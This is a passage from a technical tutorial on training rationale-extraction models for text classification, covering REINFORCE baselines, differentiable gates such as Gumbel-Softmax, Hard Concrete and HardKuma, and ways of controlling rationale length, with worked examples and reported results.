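The number subtracted from the cost is called a baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged because zₜ − pₜ averages to zero, and so does any constant multiple of it. The average is zero because zₜ − pₜ equals 1 − pₜ with probability pₜ and −pₜ with probability 1 − pₜ. The baseline may vary from text to text, as long as it does not depend on the mask whose cost it is subtracted from.

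In real training the mean cost is unknown, and the simplest way to estimate it is with a moving average. After each batch, the new baseline could be 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean cost. This baseline follows the cost as it falls during training, but it is the same for an easy review and a confusing one.

*Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks* (2014) therefore adds a small network that predicts the cost from the input. It also divides the corrected cost by a running estimate of its standard deviation whenever that estimate exceeds 1. In tests on images of handwritten digits, with one or two layers of 200 binary hidden variables, training barely progressed with none of these corrections. It worked best with all three, although the cost-predicting network contributed least. The division would have no effect on the beer data, because ratings there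 run from 0 to 1 and the costs vary far too little for their standard deviation to exceed 1.

The evidence from rationale models is less encouraging. Guerreiro and Martins trained Lei and colleagues' model with and without a moving-average baseline. The table gives the results for beer appearance and hotel location, averaged over five seeds. Each rationale consists of the highest-scoring words, up to a fixed length.

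| Measure | Plain REINFORCE | With moving average |
|---|---|---|
| SST, F1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| AgNews, F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, F1 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Hotels, F1 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Beer, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Beer, token F1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Hotels, token F1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The moving average improved only the SST score. When Guerreiro and Martins selected a single contiguous span instead, the moving average raised token F1 on beer from 0.35 to 0.41. Most of these differences are smaller than those between seeds, so the comparison does not show whether the moving average helps or hurts. Its effect may be weak because it removes the mean cost but leaves the noise from the other words, which was still large in the 145-word example.

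Drawing several masks per text gives a baseline that fits the text. Kool, van Hoof and Welling, in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, use the other samples for the same input as the baseline for each sample. With N masks, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ (costᵢ − average cost of the other N − 1 masks) · ∂log p(zᵢ | x)/∂θ

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this REINFORCE leave-one-out and shows that it is unbiased, because the other masks are drawn independently of the mask they correct. It also gives an equivalent form that is easier to program, which subtracts the average cost of all N masks and then divides the sum by N − 1 instead of N.

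With two masks per text, the estimate for "delicious" in the constructed example never has the wrong sign. It is zero when the word is in both masks or neither, which happens half the time, and otherwise lies between −0.055 and −0.105. Its standard deviation is 0.042, compared with 0.070 for the average of two uncorrected estimates. Using the true mean cost would be even better, but this method needs only the masks.

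Each extra mask requires another run of the predictor, but the generator still runs only once per text if the choices are independent. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2021) reports that leave-one-out performs very well on models with discrete hidden variables, presumably because the baseline adapts as the model changes. Guerreiro and Martins did not include leave-one-out in their comparison, but it is still the better first choice for a new REINFORCE model because it has no decay rate to tune and accounts for differences between texts.

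Late in training, when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the masks sampled for a text will often be identical, which makes the leave-one-out estimate zero. Kool and colleagues also describe sampling without replacement, which rules out duplicates.

### The beer-review experiment

Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction only as a possible addition to their method. Their beer experiment nevertheless shows that sampling can train a generator to find relevant text.

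They first had to weaken the correlations between the ratings, which reach 79.1% for taste and the overall score. If beers that smell good usually look good too, praise for the smell helps predict the appearance rating, so training on that rating does not discourage the generator from selecting it.

For each aspect, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the other four. They then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors, stopping when the correlation in the selected set began to rise sharply. They used 10,000 reviews for development. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 50%.

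They trained a separate model for each remaining aspect. The generator used 200 recurrent units in each direction, and the version with linked choices had another 30 to keep track of earlier selections. They tuned the length penalty so that both versions selected similar amounts of text. They decided when to stop training based on the cost on the development set, without using the annotations.

They tested the models on the 994 reviews with sentence-level annotations. The table gives precision against these annotations and, in brackets, the share of text selected, both in percent.

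| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent generator | 96.3 (14) | 95.1 (7) | 80.2 (7) |
| Reimplementation by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8 (13) | 95.1 (7) | 80.5 (7) |
| Attention | 80.6 (13) | 88.4 (7) | 65.3 (7) |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 38.3 (13) | 21.6 (7) | 24.9 (7) |

The attention model reads the whole review and averages the word vectors using learned weights. Its rationale is the words with the highest weights. The SVM, a linear classifier on single words and word pairs, selects those with the highest learned weights. The generator beats attention by about 16 points on appearance, 7 on smell and 15 on palate. A lucky training run is an unlikely explanation, given the close agreement with the reimplementation.

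Part of the generator's advantage over the attention model may come from the contiguity penalty, which encourages the generator to select phrases. The attention model has no such penalty. Neighbouring words usually belong to the same sentence, so a generator that selects one relevant word tends to select several correct ones.

In the learning curves for smell, precision was low during the first passes over the data, whether the generator's choices were independent or linked, and rose only after several passes of exploration. Random-looking rationales early in a run are therefore not a reason to abandon it.

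These scores also depend on how the training data were selected, because words about a correlated aspect count as errors when precision is measured. Repeating the selection on another dataset requires ratings for several aspects of each item, which many datasets lack.

Precision against sentence-level annotations measures whether the generator selects words from the right sentences, but not whether those words are the informative ones. It can also count words about another aspect as correct, since some sentences cover two. In one review printed by Lei and colleagues, a single sentence comments on the beer's look ("not terribly impressive though") and then describes its smell. If annotators label that sentence with both aspects, words about the smell count as correct for the appearance model.

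Recall can be roughly estimated for appearance, where annotators marked about 18% of the words. If a model selects 14% of the text with 96.3% precision, the marked words it selects make up 13.5% of the text, or about three quarters of all marked words. For smell and palate, the precision and selection rate alone are not enough to estimate how much evidence the model missed.

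## Training through differentiable random gates

REINFORCE uses the predictor only to compute the loss for a sampled mask. But the predictor is a neural network, so backpropagation can also compute how the loss would change if the mask entry for "delicious" were slightly larger. Differentiable gates let the generator learn from this gradient by replacing each binary sample with a random number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the generator's output. The generator's gradients are usually less noisy than with REINFORCE, but the mask is no longer strictly binary during training.

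### Reparameterization

Reparameterization means writing a random sample as a differentiable function of the network's output and noise from a fixed distribution. For example, a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s can be written as m + s·ε, where ε is drawn from the standard normal distribution. Backpropagation treats ε as a constant, so the sample changes by 1 per unit of m and by ε per unit of s.

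For a mask, the noise is one uniform random number u per word, and each gate zₜ is a function of u and the generator's parameters θ. The gradient of the expected cost is then

∂J/∂θ = E[ Σ ∂cost/∂zₜ · ∂zₜ/∂θ ], summed over words t and averaged over the noise

REINFORCE multiplies every word's term in the gradient by the same number, the cost of the whole mask. With differentiable gates, each word has its own factor, ∂cost/∂zₜ, which measures how much that word's gate affects the cost.

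A coin flip also has this form, since the generator can select a word whenever u is greater than 1 − p. But it still passes no useful gradient, because reparameterization only helps if the gate changes continuously with the generator's output.

### The Gumbel-Softmax gate

The rule u > 1 − p is equivalent to

log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u)) > 0

Two groups independently replaced this threshold with a smooth curve: Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Their gate is

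z = σ( [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / τ )

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The name Gumbel-Softmax comes from the general version, which chooses among any number of options. It adds noise from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each option, divides by τ and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. With two options, only the difference between the two noise terms matters, and that difference has the same distribution as log(u/(1 − u)). Maddison and colleagues call the two-option version Binary Concrete.

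The table shows the gate for a word with p = 0.6 at three values of u.

| | u = 0.3 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| τ = 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

At every temperature, the gate is above 0.5 exactly when the coin flip would have selected the word. A low temperature brings the gates close to 0 or 1 but makes the gradient less reliable. The derivative of the gate z with respect to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), is z(1 − z)/τ. At τ = 0.1, this is 2.5 for a gate of 0.5 but practically zero for u = 0.8, so a few draws contribute most of the gradient.

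Jang and colleagues handle this trade-off by starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training, with a minimum of 0.5 in one experiment. Maddison and colleagues recommend 2/3 as a starting point when searching for a fixed temperature. For binary choices, they also advise staying at or below 1, where the gate's density has no peak in the middle of the interval. With such a peak, the generator could learn to half-select words.

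### Less noise, some bias

The Gumbel-Softmax gradient is correct on average for a model with fractional gates but biased for the model with binary gates. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) says only that one might hope it approximates the true gradient.

The constructed text from the REINFORCE section shows how large the bias and noise can be. Suppose the error in the predicted rating falls linearly from 0.5 to 0.2 as the gate for "delicious" rises from 0 to 1, and each word's penalty is 0.05 times its gate. With p = 0.5 and τ = 1, the gradient estimates for the logit of "delicious" are as follows.

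| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation, 2 words | Standard deviation, 145 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, mean cost subtracted | −0.04 | 0.0125 | 0.15 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | −0.027 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The exact gradient for binary gates is −0.04, so the Gumbel-Softmax estimate is a third too small on average. But its noise does not grow with the length of the text, because the gates of the other 144 words don't affect the derivative for "delicious". The estimates for "the" also always have the right sign, whereas REINFORCE gave the wrong sign for half of the masks. A real predictor reads words in combination, so the other gates would add some noise, and the bias could change the sign of the estimate.

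Jang and colleagues compared gradient estimators on images of handwritten digits. With binary hidden variables, Gumbel-Softmax reached a test loss of 58.5 when predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half, compared with 72.0 for REINFORCE. When the task was to model whole digits, the losses were 105.0 and 112.2, respectively. Maddison and colleagues made the comparison with VIMCO, a stronger method whose baseline works much like leave-one-out, and neither method was consistently better. The advantage over REINFORCE is therefore less certain when REINFORCE has a good baseline.

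A variant called straight-through Gumbel-Softmax rounds the gate to 0 or 1 before the predictor uses it but computes the gradient as if the gate had not been rounded. The predictor therefore trains on binary masks, but the rounding adds a further mismatch between the gradient and the model. In Jang and colleagues' tests with binary variables, the straight-through variant did worse than the unrounded gate on both tasks, with losses of 59.3 and 111.5.

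### Hard Concrete gates reach exactly 0 and 1

An unrounded Gumbel-Softmax gate never reaches 0. A gate of 0.01 shrinks a word's embedding to a hundredth of its size, but the smaller embedding still identifies the word, and a network can learn weights large enough to recover it. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) therefore treat any non-zero gate as leaking information in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*

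Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, had already solved this problem for another purpose, removing unneeded weights from neural networks. Their Hard Concrete gate takes a Binary Concrete sample s, stretches it from the interval (0, 1) to a wider interval (l, r), and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

z = min(1, max(0, l + (r − l)·s)), with l < 0 and r > 1

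Louizos and colleagues use l = −0.1, r = 1.1 and a temperature of 2/3. Every s below 1/12 then gives a gate of exactly 0, and every s above 11/12 gives exactly 1. The probability that the gate is not zero has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ( log(p/(1 − p)) − τ·log(−l/r) )

With p = 0.5, the probability that the gate is nonzero is 0.83. The gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and fractional in the remaining 66%. The parameter p is therefore no longer the probability of selecting the word. The formula is still useful because it makes the expected length of the rationale differentiable.

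Louizos and colleagues suggested trying the gate in models with binary latent variables, and a rationale model is one of these.

### HardKuma

Bastings and colleagues applied the same stretching and clipping to the Kumaraswamy distribution. They chose it because it closely resembles the better-known Beta distribution, whose two shape parameters they found easier to reason about. They report no comparison with Hard Concrete gates.

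A Kumaraswamy variable K lies strictly between 0 and 1, and its shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The generator outputs both for every word. A larger a moves the gate towards 1, and a larger b moves it towards 0. The cumulative distribution function, which is the probability that K is at most k, is

F(k) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ

Solving F(k) = u for k gives the inverse:

F⁻¹(u) = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

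Applying the inverse to a uniform random number produces a Kumaraswamy sample. The Beta distribution has no such simple inverse, which makes it harder to reparameterize. A HardKuma gate h then takes three steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute k = F⁻¹(u).
2. Stretch the sample: t = l + (r − l)·k.
3. Clip it: h = min(1, max(0, t)).

The gate is 0 whenever t is at or below 0, which means that k is at most −l/(r − l). It is 1 whenever t is at or above 1. The two probabilities are therefore

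P(h = 0) = F( −l/(r − l) )

P(h = 1) = 1 − F( (1 − l)/(r − l) )

Take a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1. The first formula gives F(0.1/1.2) = 1 − (1 − √0.0833)^0.5, or about 0.157. The second gives 1 − F(1.1/1.2), or about 0.206. The remaining probability, about 0.637, belongs to gates strictly between 0 and 1. Three draws show the possible outcomes:

| u | k | t | Gate h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
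| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The model then multiplies each word's embedding by its gate, runs the predictor and computes the loss. A single backward pass of ordinary backpropagation gives the gradients for both networks. This method doesn't require a baseline or the log-probability of the mask, but the predictor must be differentiable with respect to the mask and accept fractional entries. This rules out deleting the hidden words or using a boosting classifier as the predictor.

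Multiplying by the gate also assumes that a vector of zeros carries no information. De Cao and colleagues avoid this assumption by blending in a learned vector instead of zeros, and HardKuma gates could do the same.

Wasserman and Mateos (2024), in *Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution*, traced failed training runs to the way standard libraries compute the inverse. When b is very large, (1 − u)^(1/b) is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the sample becomes exactly 0. With b at about 17 million, this happened to 39% of PyTorch's samples. The rounding also produced infinite gradients, which turned the network's parameters into invalid numbers. Clipping does not prevent this in a HardKuma gate, because multiplying the clip's zero slope by an infinite derivative also gives an invalid number.

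Dropping a word requires nothing like so large a b, but a long training run draws a great many gates, and a single invalid gradient can ruin it. The remedy is to compute the sample through logarithms:

k = exp( log(1 − eˣ)/a ), with x = log(1 − u)/b

Wasserman and Mateos compute log(1 − eˣ) as log(−expm1(x)) when x is at least −log 2 and as log1p(−exp(x)) when x is lower. The functions expm1 and log1p compute eˣ − 1 and log(1 + x) without rounding errors near zero. Implementers still have to handle such errors themselves. For example, *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026), which uses Kumaraswamy distributions to estimate ratios of probability densities, adds its own corrected power function for values near the ends of the interval.

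### Clipped gates and fractional gates

A gate clipped to 0 or 1 passes no gradient from the prediction loss to a and b. In the example with u = 0.5, raising a from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the gate from 0.575 to 0.583, and the predictor's derivative shows whether this reduces the loss. With u = 0.1, the same change moves t from −0.057 to −0.054, but the gate stays at 0, so the prediction loss does not change. With a = b = 0.5, the gate is clipped in 36% of draws.

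The gradient is still correct on average for the model with HardKuma gates, because the clipped gate has kinks but no jumps. Louizos and colleagues don't expect the missing gradients to cause serious problems, because the most common activation function in neural networks also has a slope of zero on one side, and because the noise smooths the gate on average.

This argument is weaker once the generator is confident. If a stays at 0.5 and b rises to 20, the probability of a zero gate is 0.999, and only about one draw in 900 carries any gradient from the prediction loss. A generator that wrongly drops an important word early in training may therefore take a long time to recover it. A penalty on expected length makes recovery harder because it acts directly on P(h = 0) and favors dropping the word on every draw. REINFORCE has a similar problem, because a generator that selects a word with probability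 0.001 rarely samples the word's effect on the prediction loss.

The selection is also not fully binary in training. With a = b = 0.5, nearly two thirds of the gates are fractional. A gate of 0.575 shrinks the word's embedding, but only a gate of exactly 0 hides the word from the predictor. The selection rate should therefore count every non-zero gate, as Bastings and colleagues do when they report precision.

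A penalty on the number of non-zero gates discourages fractional gates to some extent, because a gate of 0.01 adds as much to the penalty as a gate of 1. But some fractional gates can still remain after training.

### Predicting without random draws

A trained model should always give the same rationale for a given text, so it needs a deterministic rule for setting the gates. Bastings and colleagues compare three probabilities for each word: that its gate is 0, is 1, or lies strictly between them. If 0 or 1 is the most probable, the gate takes that value. If the interval between them is the most probable, the gate takes the mean of the unstretched Kumaraswamy variable.

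For a = b = 0.5, the interval between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome, with a probability of 0.637, and the gate is 0.533. The trained model can therefore still pass words to the predictor at partial strength. A displayed rationale should include these words, because the predictor used them.

The other gates have simpler rules. Hard Concrete removes the noise and uses min(1, max(0, l + (r − l)·p)), which gives 0 when p is at most 1/12 and 1 when p is at least 11/12. With Gumbel-Softmax, both groups of developers switch to binary values for evaluation, so the predictor receives masks that it rarely or never received in training.

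Rounding every fractional HardKuma gate up to 1 would make the displayed rationale match the predictor's input exactly, but would create the same mismatch with training. Anyone who rounds the gates should measure accuracy with the rounded mask.

### Results on beer reviews

Bastings and colleagues compared HardKuma with their reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' model, which uses Bernoulli draws and REINFORCE. On each aspect, the two models selected the same share of the text. All figures in the table are percentages.

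| Aspect | Text selected | Precision, Bernoulli | Precision, HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Smell | 7 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Palate | 7 | 80.5 | 89.8 |

The largest gain is on palate, where the share of selected words outside the annotated sentences fell from 19.5% to 10.2%. HardKuma also predicted the ratings with a lower squared error when the models selected little text, but the difference shrank as they selected more.

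The models differed in how they controlled rationale length as well as in their gates. For HardKuma, Bastings and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, which adjusts the penalty during training until the model reaches a target selection rate. They used fixed penalties for the Bernoulli model because training became unstable when they tried the multiplier there. They also report a single precision figure per model and aspect, with no spread over seeds, so the gain of 1.7 points on smell could be chance, though the gain of 9.3 points on palate is harder to attribute to chance.

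De Cao and colleagues compare the training methods more cleanly, although their task was to explain an already trained classifier. For SST sentences of up to 25 words, they searched exhaustively for the smallest selection that preserved the classifier's prediction. They then optimized a separate mask for each sentence to look for the same selection, using either Hard Concrete gates or REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline.

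| Measure, in percent | REINFORCE | Hard Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an optimal selection | 9 | 33 |
| Token F1 against the optimal selection | 74 | 81 |
| Words kept | 33 | 31 |

Both methods used the same objective and kept similar amounts of text, so the difference comes from the optimization. Even so, the differentiable gates missed the optimum in two thirds of these short sentences. The classifier was also fixed, whereas in joint training the predictor changes along with the generator.

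On this evidence, differentiable gates are the better first choice for a new model with a neural predictor. REINFORCE is still needed when the predictor cannot accept fractional masks or is not differentiable.

### Sparse attention in natural language inference

Bastings and colleagues also used HardKuma gates inside an attention mechanism for natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. They used data from the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus.

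The Decomposable Attention model computes a weight for every pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word. Normally a softmax makes all of these weights positive. Bastings and colleagues replaced each weight with a HardKuma gate and set a target of 10% non-zero gates. In the trained model, 8.5% of the gates were non-zero, and test accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 86.5% for their version of the original model.

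Losing one point of accuracy while removing more than 90% of the links is a good result for sparse attention, but it supports a weaker claim than masking the input would, because a zero cell removes only the link between two words. The Decomposable Attention model compares each word's own vector with a weighted sum of the words linked to it, then adds up the results for all words. A word with no links therefore still contributes its own vector to the prediction.

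A small number of links can also involve many words. For a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8 words, 8.5% of the 112 cells is about ten, which is enough to link all eight hypothesis words to ten different premise words. The non-zero cells show which pairs of words the model aligned, but they do not identify a small part of the text that was sufficient for the prediction.

The Decomposable Attention model has no recurrent encoder, so each vector represents only its own word. In a model that first encodes the sentences in context, a zero cell would guarantee even less, because each vector could also carry information about other words. Masking after encoding fails for the same reason.

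## Setting the length and contiguity of the rationale

The prediction loss is usually lowest when the generator selects nearly every word, because a capable predictor can learn to ignore words that add no information. Keeping rationales short therefore requires another mechanism, such as a penalty in the training objective, a target selection rate or a rule that shortens the rationale after training.

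### Penalizing words and switches

Lei and colleagues add two terms to the squared error of each sampled mask:

Ω(z) = λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The sparsity penalty is λ₁ times the number of selected words. The contiguity penalty is λ₂ times the number of switches between selected and unselected neighbours. A selected phrase in the middle of a text has two switches, one at each end, however long it is.

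For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the middle of the three values they tried, and λ₂ = 0.0006, masks over a ten-word text have these penalties:

| Mask | Words selected | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011100010 | 4 | 4 | 0.0036 |
| 0011110000 | 4 | 2 | 0.0024 |
| 0011111110 | 7 | 2 | 0.0033 |
| 1111111111 | 10 | 0 | 0.0030 |

The top two masks select the same number of words, but the scattered one has a 50% higher penalty. Filling its three-word gap adds 0.0009 for the extra words and removes two switches worth 0.0012, so the penalty falls even if the three words are useless. With λ₂ at twice λ₁, this holds for any gap of up to three words. The contiguity penalty therefore makes some rationales longer, and in a text this short, even selecting every word gives a lower penalty than the scattered mask.

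These small numbers matter because the prediction loss is also small, at 0.0087 for the best full-text network. In a 145-word review, a rationale of twenty words in two phrases has a penalty of 0.0060 for the words and 0.0024 for the switches, or 0.0084 in total. Selecting the whole review would carry a penalty of 0.0435, five times the full-text network's loss.

A phrase is worth selecting only if it lowers the squared error by more than its penalty. A six-word phrase in the middle of a review has a penalty of 0.0030. If the prediction without it is off by half a star, or 0.1 on the rescaled ratings, the squared error is 0.0100, and the phrase must bring it below 0.0070. If λ₁ is too high, no phrase achieves this and the generator learns to select nothing.

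### Why a fixed weight does not fix the length

The weight λ₁ sets the penalty for each selected word, so the length of the rationale depends on how much each word improves the prediction relative to that penalty. This improvement varies with the task, the loss function and the strength of the predictor. On AskUbuntu, where the loss compares similarities between questions instead of ratings, Lei and colleagues searched values of λ₁ from 0.008 to 0.015, about forty times those for the beer reviews. A weight tuned on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another.

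The weight also can't be chosen by validation accuracy alone, because longer rationales tend to score higher. On AskUbuntu, the recurrent generator's best run on the development set selected 32.8% of the words. A run that selected 11.6% scored only 0.4 points lower in mean average precision on that set.

Some rationale lengths may be unattainable at any penalty weight. In this constructed example, the evidence is two ten-word phrases that are informative only together, and there is no contiguity penalty. The last column uses a different penalty, which adds 0.0010 for each word beyond the tenth.

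| Words selected | Squared error | Total cost, λ₁ = 0.0003 | Total cost, λ₁ = 0.0008 | Total cost, charge above ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

With a length penalty of 0.0003 per word, selecting both phrases gives the lowest loss, while at 0.0008 selecting nothing does. As the penalty rises past 0.00055, the best selection drops from twenty words to zero, so no penalty in this range favors a ten-word rationale.

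### Charging only above a target

The last column of the example is a hinge penalty, which is zero up to a target length and rises beyond it. Jain and colleagues use this form in their version of Lei and colleagues' model. For a text of L words and a desired share d, their penalty is

Ω(z) = λ₁ · max(0, Σzₜ/L − d) + λ₂ · Σ|zₜ − zₜ₋₁|/(L − 1)

With d = 0.2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, the scattered mask 0011100010 has a length term of 0.2 because it selects 40% of the words. Its four switches, out of nine possible, add 0.22. The contiguous mask 0011110000 has the same length term, but its two switches add only 0.11.

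A hinge makes the exact weight less important. In the constructed example, any hinge penalty above 0.0009 per extra word produces a ten-word rationale, whereas the plain penalty does not produce one at any weight. Dividing by L also makes the same weights usable for short and long texts, although it lowers the penalty for each extra word in a long text.

The hinge penalty applies to each sampled mask, so a generator whose selection probabilities are not close to 0 or 1 incurs a penalty even if its average length is on target. If the target is two words out of ten and the generator selects each word with probability 0.2, it selects two on average but often selects three or more, and the expected excess is 4.8% of the text. A generator that always selects the same two words has no excess.

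In practice, the hinge still required a search. Jain and colleagues ran twenty trials per search, drawing λ₁ from 0.01 to 1 and λ₂ from four values between 0 and 2, and had to search again whenever they changed the desired length. In many trials the generator still selected either the whole document or nothing. A hinge weight that would work at the optimum doesn't help if training is too noisy to reach the optimum.

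### Computing the expected penalty

Bastings and colleagues compute the penalties as exact averages over the random gates and control the length with a Lagrange multiplier.

Let qₜ be the probability that the gate of word t is not zero. For a HardKuma gate, this is 1 − P(h = 0), or 1 − F(−l/(r − l)). Each word adds 1 to the count with probability qₜ and 0 otherwise, so

expected number selected = Σ qₜ

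A switch between two neighbours occurs if the left gate is non-zero and the right one is zero, or the reverse. When the gates are independent given the text, the probability of each case is a product:

expected switches = Σ [ qₜ · (1 − qₜ₊₁) + (1 − qₜ) · qₜ₊₁ ]

If each word in a ten-word text is selected independently with probability qₜ = 0.4, the expected number of selected words is 4 and the expected number of switches is 9 × 0.48 = 4.32. A generator that always produces 0011110000 also selects four words but makes only two switches. The expected contiguity penalty is therefore lower for a generator that always selects the same phrase than for one that spreads its probability evenly. A change in gate value from 0.3 to 0.9 doesn't count as a switch, since both values are non-zero.

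Both formulas are differentiable in the generator's parameters, so these penalties, unlike those of Lei and colleagues, add no sampling noise to the gradient. The formulas also hold for binary masks, where qₜ is the selection probability. A REINFORCE model with independent choices can therefore compute the penalties exactly and use sampling only for the prediction loss. This doesn't work for Jain and colleagues' hinge, because applying the hinge to an average doesn't give the average of the hinge.

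When the choices are linked, each qₜ depends on the gates drawn before it. Bastings and colleagues then compute each term given the sampled earlier gates, so the penalty is again an estimate.

### Adjusting the weight during training

To set the selection rate directly, Bastings and colleagues treat length as a constraint. Let R be the expected selection rate and d the target. The constrained problem is to minimize the prediction loss subject to R = d, and its Lagrangian form is

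max over λ, min over both networks: prediction loss + λ · (R − d)

Training updates the networks to lower the sum, with the Lagrange multiplier λ acting as an ordinary penalty weight, and updates λ to raise it. The derivative of the sum with respect to λ is R − d, the selection rate minus the target, so λ rises when the model selects too much and falls when it selects too little. λ stops changing only when the rate equals the target.

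With the multiplier, researchers can set a target selection rate, such as 10% of the text, instead of searching over λ₁. The general objective can also include a target for the number of switches. For the beer reviews, however, Bastings and colleagues used the multiplier only for the selection rate and picked a fixed contiguity weight from four values between 0.0001 and 0.0004. They report that the models selected exactly the specified percentage of text, although their sparse attention model selected slightly less than its target.

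Their paper does not give an update rule for λ, so anyone reproducing the results should take it from the released code. The simplest rule follows the derivative:

λ ← λ + η · (R − d)

Here η is a step size. *Taming VAEs* (2018) gives an alternative called GECO, developed for variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and reconstruct it. There the constraint limits the reconstruction error, but the rule works for any constraint. It keeps a moving average C of the excess and multiplies instead of adding:

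C ← α · C + (1 − α) · (R − d)

λ ← λ · exp(η · C)

The table shows both rules for a target of 10%, with λ starting at 1, η = 1 and α = 0.5. The selection rates are invented and change much faster than they would between real batches.

| Batch | Selection rate | Excess | Averaged excess | λ, additive rule | λ, GECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | +0.20 | +0.20 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 14% | +0.04 | +0.12 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
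| 3 | 6% | −0.04 | +0.04 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 4% | −0.06 | −0.01 | 1.14 | 1.42 |

In the third batch the rate is already below the target, but GECO still raises λ because the average includes the earlier excess. *Taming VAEs* uses α = 0.99, which averages over roughly the last hundred batches. This smooths out differences between batches but delays the response further.

The additive rule can overshoot too. It adds up the past excess, so λ peaks just as the rate reaches the target. The rate then keeps falling and may oscillate around the target for some time. A smaller step size helps, as does adding a term proportional to the current excess, which responds as soon as the rate crosses the target.

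Under GECO, λ stays positive, so it can discourage selection but never reward it. If 6% of the text is enough to keep the prediction loss low, λ shrinks towards zero and the rate may remain at 6%. In Bastings and colleagues' objective, λ may be any real number, and a negative value would push the rate up to the target. Keeping λ positive suits builders who want a ceiling on the rate, while letting it go negative suits those who want the same rate in every model.

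The starting value of λ needs care. GECO starts at λ = 1, but here λ multiplies a share of the text, so in a 145-word review the penalty is 0.0069 per word. This is 23 times the weight of 0.0003 in the earlier example, which would correspond to λ = 0.0435. A large early multiplier makes an autoencoder concentrate on accurate reconstruction, but it makes a rationale model remove words before the predictor has learned which ones matter. With clipped gates, the model is then slow to recover those words.

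A multiplier also does not guarantee stable training. In Bastings and colleagues' unstable runs with Bernoulli masks, the generator sometimes selected all the words, and they do not explain why. This may be because every change in λ changes the loss for all masks, which adds to the noise in REINFORCE and makes a running-average baseline out of date. Jain and colleagues found that their BERT-based version of the HardKuma model also tended to select everything or nothing, even though it used the multiplier with the original settings.

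### Forcing the length at test time

Because both joint models tended to collapse, Jain and colleagues cut every rationale to a fixed length k before giving it to the predictor. They used two rules. The top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring words, wherever they are. The contiguous rule keeps the span of k words with the highest total score.

Suppose the generator gives ten words these scores:

0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05

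For k = 4, the top-k rule keeps the third, fourth, fifth and ninth words, which gives the mask 0011100010. The best four-word span runs from the third word to the sixth, with a total score of 2.70, and gives the mask 0011110000. It replaces the ninth word, which scores 0.85, with the sixth, which scores 0.30. Finding the best span takes little computation, since moving the span by one word only requires adding one score and subtracting another.

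The table gives Jain and colleagues' F1 scores under both rules, averaged over seeds, with FRESH taking its word scores from attention weights.

| Dataset and share kept | Lei and colleagues, top-k | Lei and colleagues, span | FRESH, top-k | FRESH, span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AgNews, 20% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
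| Movies, 30% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Restricting the rationale to a single span lowers performance by up to five points on most datasets but improves it on Evidence Inference, where annotators mark a snippet of the abstract as the evidence.

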